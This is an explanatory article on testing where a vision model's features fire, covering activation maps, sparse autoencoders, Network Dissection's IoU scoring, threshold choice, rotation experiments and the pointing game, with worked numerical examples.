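# Checking where a vision model's features fire, using segmentation masks and synthetic images

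## What a feature map shows and what it is checked against

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and produces an output such as a label, a caption or an outline of the objects. The network has many layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for, usually one feature at a time. A feature is a single quantity that the network computes, such as the output of one neuron. Researchers describe it with a word or phrase for what it responds to, such as "dogs" or "water".

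A feature in a vision model usually has a value at many places in the image, so a researcher can draw it as an activation map, a picture that is bright where the value is high and dark where it is zero. If a feature means "dog", its map should be bright on dogs, and a researcher can check this against a record of where the dogs are.

### From an image to a map

A convolutional network produces feature maps as part of its normal computation. Each filter moves across the image in small steps, computing the same weighted sum over a small window at each position. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. The results of one filter, laid out in their original positions, form a channel, a grid with one number per position. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has 256 channels, so it gives 256 maps for every image.

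Vision transformers need more steps. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that most current models follow. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. It flattens each patch's pixel values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. Every later layer updates these vectors but keeps their length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), so the model holds one vector per patch after any layer.

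For a 256-by-256-pixel image and 16-by-16-pixel patches, the formula gives 65,536 / 256 = 256 patches, in 16 rows of 16. DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, trains on crops of this size. According to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), it also has a class vector, meant to summarise the image, and four spare vectors called registers. Each crop therefore has 261 vectors, but the five extra ones have no place on the map. Other grids are also common, such as the 14-by-14 grid for a 224-pixel image with the same patch size.

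One could draw a map for each of the 768 entries in these vectors. Single entries often respond to several unrelated things, however, and so many researchers first train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard form. For a patch vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $d$, the encoder computes

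$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible while a penalty on the size of $f(\mathbf{x})$ pushes most of its entries to zero. $f(\mathbf{x})$ is much longer than the input. It has 24,576 entries, compared with 768 in the input, in the SAE that Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. Each entry is a latent, and each latent counts as one feature. Column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $k$ contributes to the sum. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the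 $K$ largest entries for each patch.

The activation map for latent $k$ is computed one patch at a time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on a patch of dog fur, row $k$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ multiplied by $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ gives 3.1, and that the latent's entry in $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.8. The activation is their sum, 2.3. On a patch of sky the product is 0.5, so the sum is −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. The activations of all 256 patches, each written into its patch's cell, form the 16 by 16 map. If patches, rows and columns are numbered from zero, patch 37 goes into row 2, column 5, and covers pixel rows 32 to 47 and pixel columns 80 to 95. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) displays such maps by multiplying each patch of the photograph by its activation, which turns inactive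 patches black.

A feature's firing region is the set of positions where its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. A mask is a per-pixel or per-patch record of where a labelled thing is, and it can come from a human annotator, a segmentation model, or the program that generated the image. The evidence region is the part of the input image that causes the feature to fire. It can differ from the firing region because a transformer's self-attention moves information between patches. For example, a feature could fire on the grass next to a dog because of the dog.

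An activation map shows the value of one internal feature across an image, but not whether that feature affects any output. It is easy to confuse with a saliency map, since both usually appear as a coloured overlay on a photograph. A saliency map, such as one made with Grad-CAM, marks the pixels that a classifier's score for a class like "dog" depends on.

### Why a convincing heatmap is not enough

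The usual way to name a feature, which is quick, is to run the model over a large set of images, keep the few on which the feature reaches its highest values, overlay the activation map on each one, and look for what they have in common. If the maps highlight the heads in nine photographs of dogs, that is persuasive evidence for "dog", but it is about as good evidence for "fur", "snout" or "animal facing the camera", because all of these occupy the same pixels.

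*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two SAE features that fire on nearly the same images and the same regions, although one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. The images that activate another feature most strongly show birds with pale tail feathers. From those images alone, the feature could encode the tail's colour, its pose, how prominent it is, or whether the bird is flying.

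People who look at the same evidence also disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants described a feature whose images contained birds on branches. Several wrote "branches", others mentioned the texture of the bark or the colour, and one thought it might have to do with the bird's habitat or size. People's confidence isn't a reliable sign that they are right, either. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave participants the top images and heatmaps for features from six vision transformers, then asked some to click where the feature would fire on a new image and others to describe it in words. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, but those features ranked last of the six for both click accuracy and agreement between descriptions.

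Using a language model to explain features does not remove the ambiguity. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic ways of explaining a feature. One gives a vision-language model the feature's five top images. The other gives the model a blank white image, adds the feature's direction to its activations, and prompts it to describe the image. The team then examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their explanations matched the firing region. Many of these features seemed to concern the background, yet when heatmaps were laid over the top images, the InternVL3 model named an animal for 125 of them. When the researchers instead hid every patch outside the firing region, the model named an animal for 19 of the same 300 features.

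The choice of images also affects what a feature appears to detect. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a feature that fires on Brazilian imagery and found a candidate, but on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the images that activated it most were of lamps. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) makes the more worrying point that somebody could deliberately build a network whose top images misrepresent what a unit usually responds to.

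A gallery of top images also shows only the images on which the feature fired most strongly. It leaves out every dog on which the feature stayed at zero, and all the cushions and cats on which it fired weakly. Counting those requires the feature's activations on a whole set of images, called the probe dataset, and masks for the things in them.

### Four claims about a "dog" feature

Suppose a researcher has done all this and reports that latent $k$ is a dog feature. That could mean any of four things:

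- Location: the feature fires on dog regions.
- Description: "dog" is the best description of what it responds to.
- Cause: dog pixels make it fire.
- Use: the model uses it to recognise dogs.

Testing the location claim requires only observation. Researchers compare the firing region with the dog mask on every image of the probe dataset and compute a score. A common score is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used it to label the channels of convolutional networks. Synthetic scenes allow the same comparison with exact masks, because the program or renderer that makes them records where every object is.

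A common practical criterion, according to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. This criterion is lenient. If most of the furry things in the probe dataset are dogs, a fur feature will classify dogs rather well and could therefore count as representing dogs.

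A score for "dog" alone therefore cannot settle the description claim. The test has to compare "dog" with other descriptions on images where their predictions differ, such as a hairless dog, a fur coat on a hanger, or a cat. Competing descriptions of one unit are easy to find. Bau and colleagues' method labelled one AlexNet channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a neuron that other methods describe with coarse labels such as "Dog" gets the description "Short Dense Coat". A dataset with masks for dogs but not for coats cannot show which of those two descriptions is better. Synthetic scenes help because their maker can vary one property and hold the rest fixed. Another kind of test needs no masks. A person or a model sees the proposed description and two new images, and judges which image activates the feature more.

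Testing the cause claim requires changing the image. Observation isn't enough because dogs appear with leashes, lawns and owners, and a feature that responds to leashes would still fire near dogs. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) applies the insertion test to SAE features. The test starts from a blank image, adds patches of the original in order of their supposed importance, and records how quickly the activation returns. If dog pixels are the evidence region, adding the dog patches should restore the activation. *LINE* (2026) does the opposite, using a generative model to remove the named thing from the image and measuring the change in activation. However, the edit can fail or leave artefacts, in which case a surprising result may come from the editing.

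The use claim calls for a change inside the model while the image stays the same. Stevens and colleagues set the chosen latent to zero, decode, and add back the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that the SAE had made in the first place. Because of that last step everything cancels except the feature itself. If $\mathbf{w}_k$ is column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the edited patch vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

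The researcher then runs the remaining layers on $\mathbf{x}'$ and compares the results with the original outputs. For the dog feature, the researcher checks whether the "dog" score drops while the scores for unrelated classes stay roughly the same.

Agreement with masks, however close, cannot replace this last test. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey that grades claims about features on a six-level scale, point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that words describe well. Conversely, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found features in DINOv2 that fire everywhere except on the target object but help classify it. A dog feature like this would fail a comparison with a dog mask even though the model used it to recognise dogs.

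## Scoring a feature against annotated masks

The location claim is the easiest of the four to test, and most tests of it are based on Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues treated each channel of a convolutional network as if it were a segmentation model, meaning a model that outlines things in images. Researchers mark the regions where the channel's activation exceeds a threshold and compare them with the regions that annotators outlined. The procedure involves no training.

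### The labelled images

A channel might respond to dogs, to stripes or to the colour red, so the probe dataset needs masks for all of these. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts, two Pascal datasets supplied more objects and parts, OpenSurfaces supplied materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

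| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

These rows add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account by largely the same team, gives the total as 1,197. Neither paper explains the difference. The table may count a word twice if it belongs to two categories, such as object and part.

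Broden merges synonyms, ignores position words such as "left", and keeps only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, Broden turns the Pascal-Part label "left front cat leg" into "cat" and "leg", and if the leg is black, its pixels also belong to the mask for "black".

Scene and texture labels cover whole images. The mask for "kitchen" is the entire photograph, so a channel's score for "kitchen" depends on which photographs the channel fires on and how much of them it covers, but not on where in the photograph it fires.

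### From activation map to firing region

The researcher runs the network on every image and records the channel's value at every position. Channel $k$ then gets its own threshold $T_k$, chosen so that

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

where $a_k$ is the channel's activation at a position drawn at random from all positions in all images. In other words, the channel counts as firing on the top 0.5% of its positions.

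A model with 256 patches per image has 256,000 positions across a probe dataset of 1,000 images, and the feature fires on the 1,280 with the highest values. That averages 1.28 patches per image, but the spread can be very uneven, with 40 on one photograph and none on the next thirty. Because the threshold is relative, a channel whose values reach the hundreds fires on as many positions as one whose values never exceed 2. The fixed share also limits the score a channel can reach for things like sky, which cover far more than 0.5% of the dataset.

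The activation map is a coarse grid, while the mask has a value for every pixel, so Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the mask's resolution. They use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. Halfway between a cell with the value 8 and a neighbour with the value 0, the enlarged map has the value 4. They then apply the threshold $T_k$. If $T_k$ is 6, the edge of the firing region in this example lies a quarter of the way from the first cell's centre to the second's.

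The method places each grid value at the centre of its receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the part a channel actually responds to may be off-centre, which would shift the firing region by a few pixels.

The alternative is to shrink the mask to one value per patch. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE features that correspond to a given concept in an image generator, counts a patch as inside the mask if more than half of its pixels are. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, that means at least 129 of 256. This leaves the model's activations unchanged, but it can remove thin objects from the mask. If a dog's leash never fills more than a third of any patch, it disappears from the mask, and a feature that tracks the leash perfectly would score zero.

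### Intersection over union

Write $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ for the firing region of channel $k$ in image $\mathbf{x}$, and $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ for the mask of concept $c$. The score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of pixels. The score is 1 if the firing region and the mask coincide in every image and 0 if they never overlap. Both sums run over the images before the division, so there is one ratio for the whole dataset.

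The sums include only images that have at least one label in the same category as $c$. Broden combines several sources, and its texture photographs have no object masks. A dog in one of them has no label, so without this restriction, a dog channel's correct response to it would lower the channel's score. Photographs that have object labels but no dog stay in the sums. If the channel fires on a cat in one of these, the union grows and the intersection does not.

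The calculation below is for a "dog" feature on two images of 256 patches each. The numbers are invented, and the masks are already reduced to the patch grid. Image 1 shows a large dog and image 2 a small one.

| | Firing region | Mask | In both | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 46 | 0.52 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Summed | 32 | 44 | 24 | 52 | 0.46 |

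The union for image 1 is 30 + 40 − 24 = 46, since adding the two areas counts the shared patches twice. Summing the intersections and unions across images before dividing, as Network Dissection does, gives 24/52 = 0.46. Computing an IoU for each image and averaging the two gives 0.26.

The dataset-wide score (0.46) and the per-image average (0.26) differ only because they weight the small dog differently. If the feature fired on exactly the small dog's four patches and behaved as before on the large dog, the dataset-wide score would rise only to 28/50 = 0.56, while the per-image average would rise to 0.76. If it instead outlined the large dog perfectly and still missed the small one, the dataset-wide score would be 40/46 = 0.87 and the average only 0.50.

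Summing therefore favors features that match most of the total dog area, and a few close-ups can dominate the result. Averaging favors features that match the dog in as many photographs as possible, however small the dog is. But averaging is noisier, because a small error in position changes the IoU a lot when the mask is small and the grid is coarse. If the mask is a two-by-two block of patches and the feature fires on the same block shifted by one column, its IoU for that image is only 2/6.

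Averaging also handles images without dogs badly. If the feature doesn't fire on such an image, the IoU is 0/0. If it does fire, the IoU is 0 whether it fires on one patch or two hundred. The dataset-wide score has neither problem. If we add a third image with no dog, and the feature fires on 20 patches of a cat, the score falls from 24/52 to 24/72, or 0.33.

### Naming and counting detectors

Bau and colleagues compute this score for every pair of channel and concept, which gives 306,432 scores for the 256 channels in AlexNet's fifth layer and 1,197 concepts. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. Many channels exceed this threshold for more than one concept, in which case the method keeps the concept with the highest score. The label is therefore the best match among Broden's concepts, but it may not be a close one.

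A cut-off of 0.04 is low. A firing region and a mask of the same size reach it when just under 8% of each overlaps the other. The bus and aeroplane detectors that Zhou and colleagues single out as good have an IoU above 0.25. They found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. The count is therefore more useful for comparing networks than as an absolute measure of how many channels people can understand.

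The method summarises a layer by counting its unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one channel detects. Ten channels that all detect dogs add only one to this count. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. In their comparison, ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most relative to its number of channels.

The cut-off is still in use. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Network Dissection to 512 directions learned from the activations of a ResNet18. Of these, 407 passed the 0.04 cut-off, but they covered only 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects. Scene labels in Broden apply to whole images, so a count like this is weaker evidence about where the directions are active than its size suggests.

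### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. They had human descriptions of its channels from an earlier study, in which three people looked at the top image patches for each channel, wrote a short phrase and stated how confident they were. The team used the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid. Only channels whose phrase passed this check counted as interpretable and went on to the main comparison.

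In that comparison, paid online raters saw fifteen images with the channel's most strongly activating patches highlighted, together with a word or phrase. They answered yes or no to whether the word or phrase described most of the patches. The human phrases and the Network Dissection labels appeared in random order, and the raters did not know the source of each.

| Layer | Interpretable channels | Network Dissection label accepted | Human phrase accepted |
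|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

In the last layer, raters' acceptance rate for the automatic labels is within 20 percentage points of the rate for the human ones. In the first layer, the automatic labels fail for most channels. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colour and texture words suit only a minority of the channels there. The automatic labels also do poorly on textures higher up. Zhou and colleagues report that for object channels in conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human phrases. For texture channels, they accepted 39% and 96%, although there were only 23 such channels.

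The comparison is slightly unfair to the automatic labels because every human phrase in it had already passed one vote. But it also favors them by leaving out the 62 conv5 channels for which no human phrase passed, and Network Dissection may well have labeled some of those too.

A bigger limitation is that the raters saw only the top images. Their votes show that upper-layer labels usually fit those images, but not whether they fit the rest of the dataset.

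### Rotating the channels

Almost any pattern of activation might get a label when there are 1,197 concepts to choose from and the cut-off is 0.04. A 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues supported this concern. They reported that random combinations of channels seemed just as meaningful as single channels. If so, a label would reveal little about the channel that received it.

Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the channels with random mixtures of themselves. At each position, conv5 of AlexNet produces a vector of 256 numbers, $f(\mathbf{x})$. The team multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each of the 256 new numbers was a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^{\top}$ undoes it. If $g$ is the rest of the network and $\mathbf{r} = Qf(\mathbf{x})$ is the rotated vector, then

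$$g(Q^{\top}\mathbf{r}) = g(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

and a network that starts by undoing the rotation gives exactly the same answers as the original.

The team then scored the 256 mixtures in the same way as the channels and found 80% fewer unique detectors. Rotating only part of the way from the original channels to the full mixture caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the top layers of a network to work directly with rotated activations. It reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a copy retrained without the rotation.

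So the score measures a property that individual channels have and arbitrary directions usually lack, and a network can lose this property with almost no drop in accuracy. The scores also showed differences that were hard to see by eye. For a few concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random mixture looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

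A fifth of the count survived, so some random mixtures still matched concepts well enough to pass the 0.04 threshold. Passing it does not by itself prove that a channel is special.

The rotation does not show that any particular label is correct, since a channel that detects dogs and one that detects fur would both score lower when mixed with 255 others. It also doesn't show that the later layers use the channels one at a time. The comparison is only with random directions, so a carefully chosen set of directions, of the kind an SAE is designed to find, could match the concepts better than the channels do.

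The result also does not hold for every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50. The number stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no ReLU at that point. Before rotation, both networks without that ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

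They attribute this to the ReLU acting on each entry of a vector separately. Reordering the entries or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before the ReLU as after it. This is not generally true of rotations, so the ReLU distinguishes the individual entries from other directions, which nothing else in the layer does.

The vectors passed between a vision transformer's blocks do not go through a ReLU either, so the 2017 result does not support scoring their 768 raw entries. Each latent in a standard SAE has its own ReLU, which makes SAE latents more natural candidates for this kind of labelling. This is an argument by analogy, however, since the rotation experiments did not test SAEs.

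### From convolutional networks to sparse autoencoders

The results Bau and colleagues got with their method are now mostly of historical interest. AlexNet's lower layers mostly detected colours and textures, and detectors for objects and parts appeared in higher layers. Deeper networks had more unique detectors, and networks trained on places had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a place contains many objects. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

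A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. This is a check on the method, because one would expect few in a network that never received colour as input.

The team also found that networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and took this as a sign that such training was a weak source of interpretable concepts. That finding comes from older networks, nearly all of them versions of AlexNet trained on tasks like solving jigsaws made from photographs. Current models that learn without labels are different. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAE features from one such model, DINOv3, with the masks in ADE20K, a scene dataset with a label for every pixel. On almost every measure, the features recovered the annotated categories better than three older ways of decomposing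 the activations.

Researchers now apply variants of the procedure to SAE features. *ConceptScope* (2025) also uses ADE20K, but scores the activation map across all thresholds, by the area under its precision-recall curve. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) use the same 16 by 16 grid of DINOv2 patches as the example above. They say they need masks because an image-level label cannot show whether a feature fires on the object or its surroundings.

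Their version departs from Network Dissection in four ways:

- A feature fires wherever its activation is above zero, so there is no 0.5% rule.
- The score is F1, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In the example this is 48/76 = 0.63, where the IoU was 0.46.
- The counts come only from images that contain the class.
- For each class the team looks for the best feature, whereas Bau and colleagues looked for the best label for each channel.

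The last two changes affect what a good result means. The photograph with the cat has no dog in it, so it is left out of the calculation, and firing on cats in photographs without dogs doesn't lower a "dog" feature's score. When the search is by class, an SAE can also score well if a few of its features match the labels, even if the other few thousand match nothing.

Mencattini and colleagues divide the best feature's F1 for each class by the F1 of a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the class from labelled patches. They include only classes where the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6. On average, the best features of a standard SAE reached 57.5% of the probe's score, and those of a modified SAE, which encourages neighbouring patches to share features, reached 65.4%. The activation maps of standard SAEs often have holes inside the object because one concept is split across several features,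 and each hole counts as a miss.

Going from features to labels is harder. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, paired up their features, and planned to check whether the two features in each pair got the same name. Li decided in advance to make the comparison only if at least one in ten of the sampled features had a name and each group of pairs contained at least fifty named ones. None of the three settings, two with DINOv2 and one with the image-and-text model SigLIP, met these conditions, because too few features could be named from the object annotations.

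## Choosing the threshold and the score

The 0.5% rule fixes the size of a channel's firing region without using the labels. A label that covers much more or much less area cannot match that region well, even if the channel responds to exactly what the label describes. An IoU therefore means little unless it is compared with the highest IoU possible given the two sizes and the IoU expected by chance.

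### The ceiling and the chance level

Let $p$ be the share of all pixels on which the feature fires and $q$ the share that the label covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the area covered by either cannot be smaller than the larger one. So

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

Some overlap also happens by chance. If the feature fires independently of the label, a share $q$ of its firing region falls inside the mask anyway. The overlap is then $pq$, and

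$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

The table applies both formulas to Network Dissection's $p = 0.005$. Its last column gives the precision a channel needs to reach the 0.04 cut-off, where precision is the share of the firing region that lies in the mask.

| Label covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Precision needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% |
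| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | impossible |

No channel can be a detector for a label that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels across the whole set of images. A dog that fills 40 of a photograph's 256 patches, but appears in only one photograph out of fifty, covers 0.3% of the set. Broden's eleven colours divide all the pixels between them, so the average colour covers 9% and its IoU cannot exceed 0.055.

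*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units reach it. The criticism is fair for small labels, but the cut-off is strict for larger ones. If a label covers 5% of the pixels, a channel reaches 0.04 only when 42% of its firing region is in the mask, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

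The rule that only images with a label in the same category count changes $p$. Suppose half of the dataset has object labels and a dog channel fires only in that half. Its share there is 1%, so the ceiling for a 5% label is 0.20 instead of 0.10. If nine tenths of its firing were on texture photographs instead, its share on the object images would be 0.1% and the ceiling 0.02. Researchers should therefore measure $p$ on the images that enter the sum.

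### Where to put the threshold

When the threshold is a fixed quantile, as in Network Dissection, the choice of quantile affects which labels channels get. Zhou and colleagues report that a threshold stricter than 0.5% finds fewer objects, while a looser threshold, or none, matches channels with colours, textures and large regions. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes the same shift from objects to colours in 100 randomly chosen units.

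The ceiling on IoU would produce a shift like this. If $p$ rises from 0.5% to 5%, the highest possible IoU for the average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.55, while for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels it falls from 1 to 0.10. But size doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. *Clustered Compositional Explanations* also compares bands of high and low activations that contain the same number of positions, and the mix of labels still differs. The paper attributes this to neurons recognising different concepts at different activation levels. If a feature's strongest activations are on dogs and its moderate ones are on anything brown, no single threshold is right.

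Zero is an obvious threshold for an SAE latent, and Mencattini and colleagues used it. It needs no tuning, and it allows the size of the firing region to vary between latents. But an activation of 0.01 counts as much as an activation of 10. Suppose a latent fires strongly on 100 dog patches and very weakly on 900 carpet patches. Its precision for dogs is 0.10 with a threshold of zero and 1.0 with a threshold just above the carpet values. Zero has no special meaning for a feature without a ReLU.

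The 0.5% rule can also fail on SAE latents. If a latent is active on only 0.1% of patches, the top 0.5% includes many zeros, so the computed threshold is zero. Bau and colleagues define the firing region as every position *at or above* the threshold, so this latent would count as firing on every pixel of every image. The code has to test for values strictly above the threshold instead, which makes practically no difference for channels with continuously varying values.

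The remaining option is to try every threshold. Recall is the share of the mask that the firing region covers. As the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision summarises the whole curve:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

where $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at the $i$-th threshold. Take ten patches, four of them on a dog, and suppose the dog patches have the highest, second, fourth and seventh highest activations. When the threshold reaches each of them, the precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7. Each adds a quarter to the recall, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57)/4 = 0.83.

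Average precision can reach 1 whatever the label's size, because a feature that ranks all dog patches above all others gets 1. On a large set of patches, a random ranking scores about $q$, the fraction of patches the label covers. An average precision of 0.10 is therefore only slightly above chance for a label that covers 8% of the patches, but about thirty times chance for one that covers 0.3%.

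Sweeping the threshold cannot separate patches with equal activations, and most of an SAE latent's activations are exactly zero. If a latent fires on 60% of the dog patches and nowhere else, its average precision is $0.6 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is the fraction of all patches that are dog patches. For a rare label, this is just over 0.60. Showing the region where a latent fires still requires picking a threshold.

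### Concept signals in the extreme tail

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) give one argument for a strict threshold in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They worked mainly with concept vectors, which are directions fitted to labelled examples. A patch's activation is the dot product of its vector with the concept's direction. They compared patches inside labelled regions with patches from images without the concept. They left out the background of images with the concept, since self-attention might have carried the concept there.

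Activations inside and outside the labelled regions overlapped heavily. On the OpenSurfaces images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the activations inside the regions exceeded the 98th percentile of those outside. With the same overlap, if dogs covered 1% of all patches, a threshold at that percentile would correctly select 0.4% of the patches and wrongly select almost 2%, so only about one selected patch in six would be on a dog.

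The few strongest activations were much more reliable. Most images with the concept had at least one patch above the 98th percentile. The team then predicted whether an image contained a concept from its single highest patch. For most concepts, F1 (here calculated over images) peaked when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of the activations inside the labelled regions. On the COCO photographs, using the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this method reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging all patches and 0.69 for asking the model directly.

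Goldberg and colleagues trace this to attention heads that both read and write the concept's direction. If $s_i$ is the concept activation of patch $i$, such a head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A patch with an activation near zero spreads its attention evenly and gains roughly the average. A patch with a high activation attends mostly to other high ones and gains much more, so the top pulls away from the rest. After enough layers the most extreme patches take nearly all the attention. The other strong patches then all gain about the same amount, and the relative differences between them shrink again. The team proved this for a simplified head and found the predicted tails in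 real models.

A threshold that works well for detecting dogs can still work badly for outlining them. If only 5–10% of the dog patches exceed the threshold, recall is at most 0.10. IoU is also at most 0.10, because it divides the same overlap by the union of the mask and the region where the feature fires, which is at least as large as the mask.

The finding also doesn't carry over to SAE features. When Goldberg and colleagues repeated the detection test with an SAE trained on CLIP, the results were similar whether the threshold admitted a small or a large part of the tail. On COCO, using the highest patch (0.578) did no better than averaging all patches (0.579). They suggest that the sparsity penalty in SAE training may spread the evidence over more patches. Their results are a reason to try strict thresholds on concept vectors, but not on SAE latents.

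### The pointing game

The pointing game needs no threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to compare saliency maps. For each object category in an image, they take the highest point of the map. The point counts as a hit if it lies on any annotated instance of the category, and as a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a category is hits divided by hits plus misses, and the final score is the mean over categories. The same procedure works on a feature's activation map.

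They also widened each annotated region by 15 pixels, because one of the methods they compared produced coarse maps that would otherwise have been at a disadvantage. Its maps had only 7 cells along an image's shorter side of 224 pixels, so each cell was 32 pixels wide.

The probability that a randomly chosen point hits an object equals the object's share of the image. In a collection of close-ups where dogs fill 60% of the frame, a feature unrelated to dogs would hit them 60% of the time. The margin raises this chance level further. A 50-by-50-pixel object covers 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, but with 15 extra pixels on every side it covers almost 13%.

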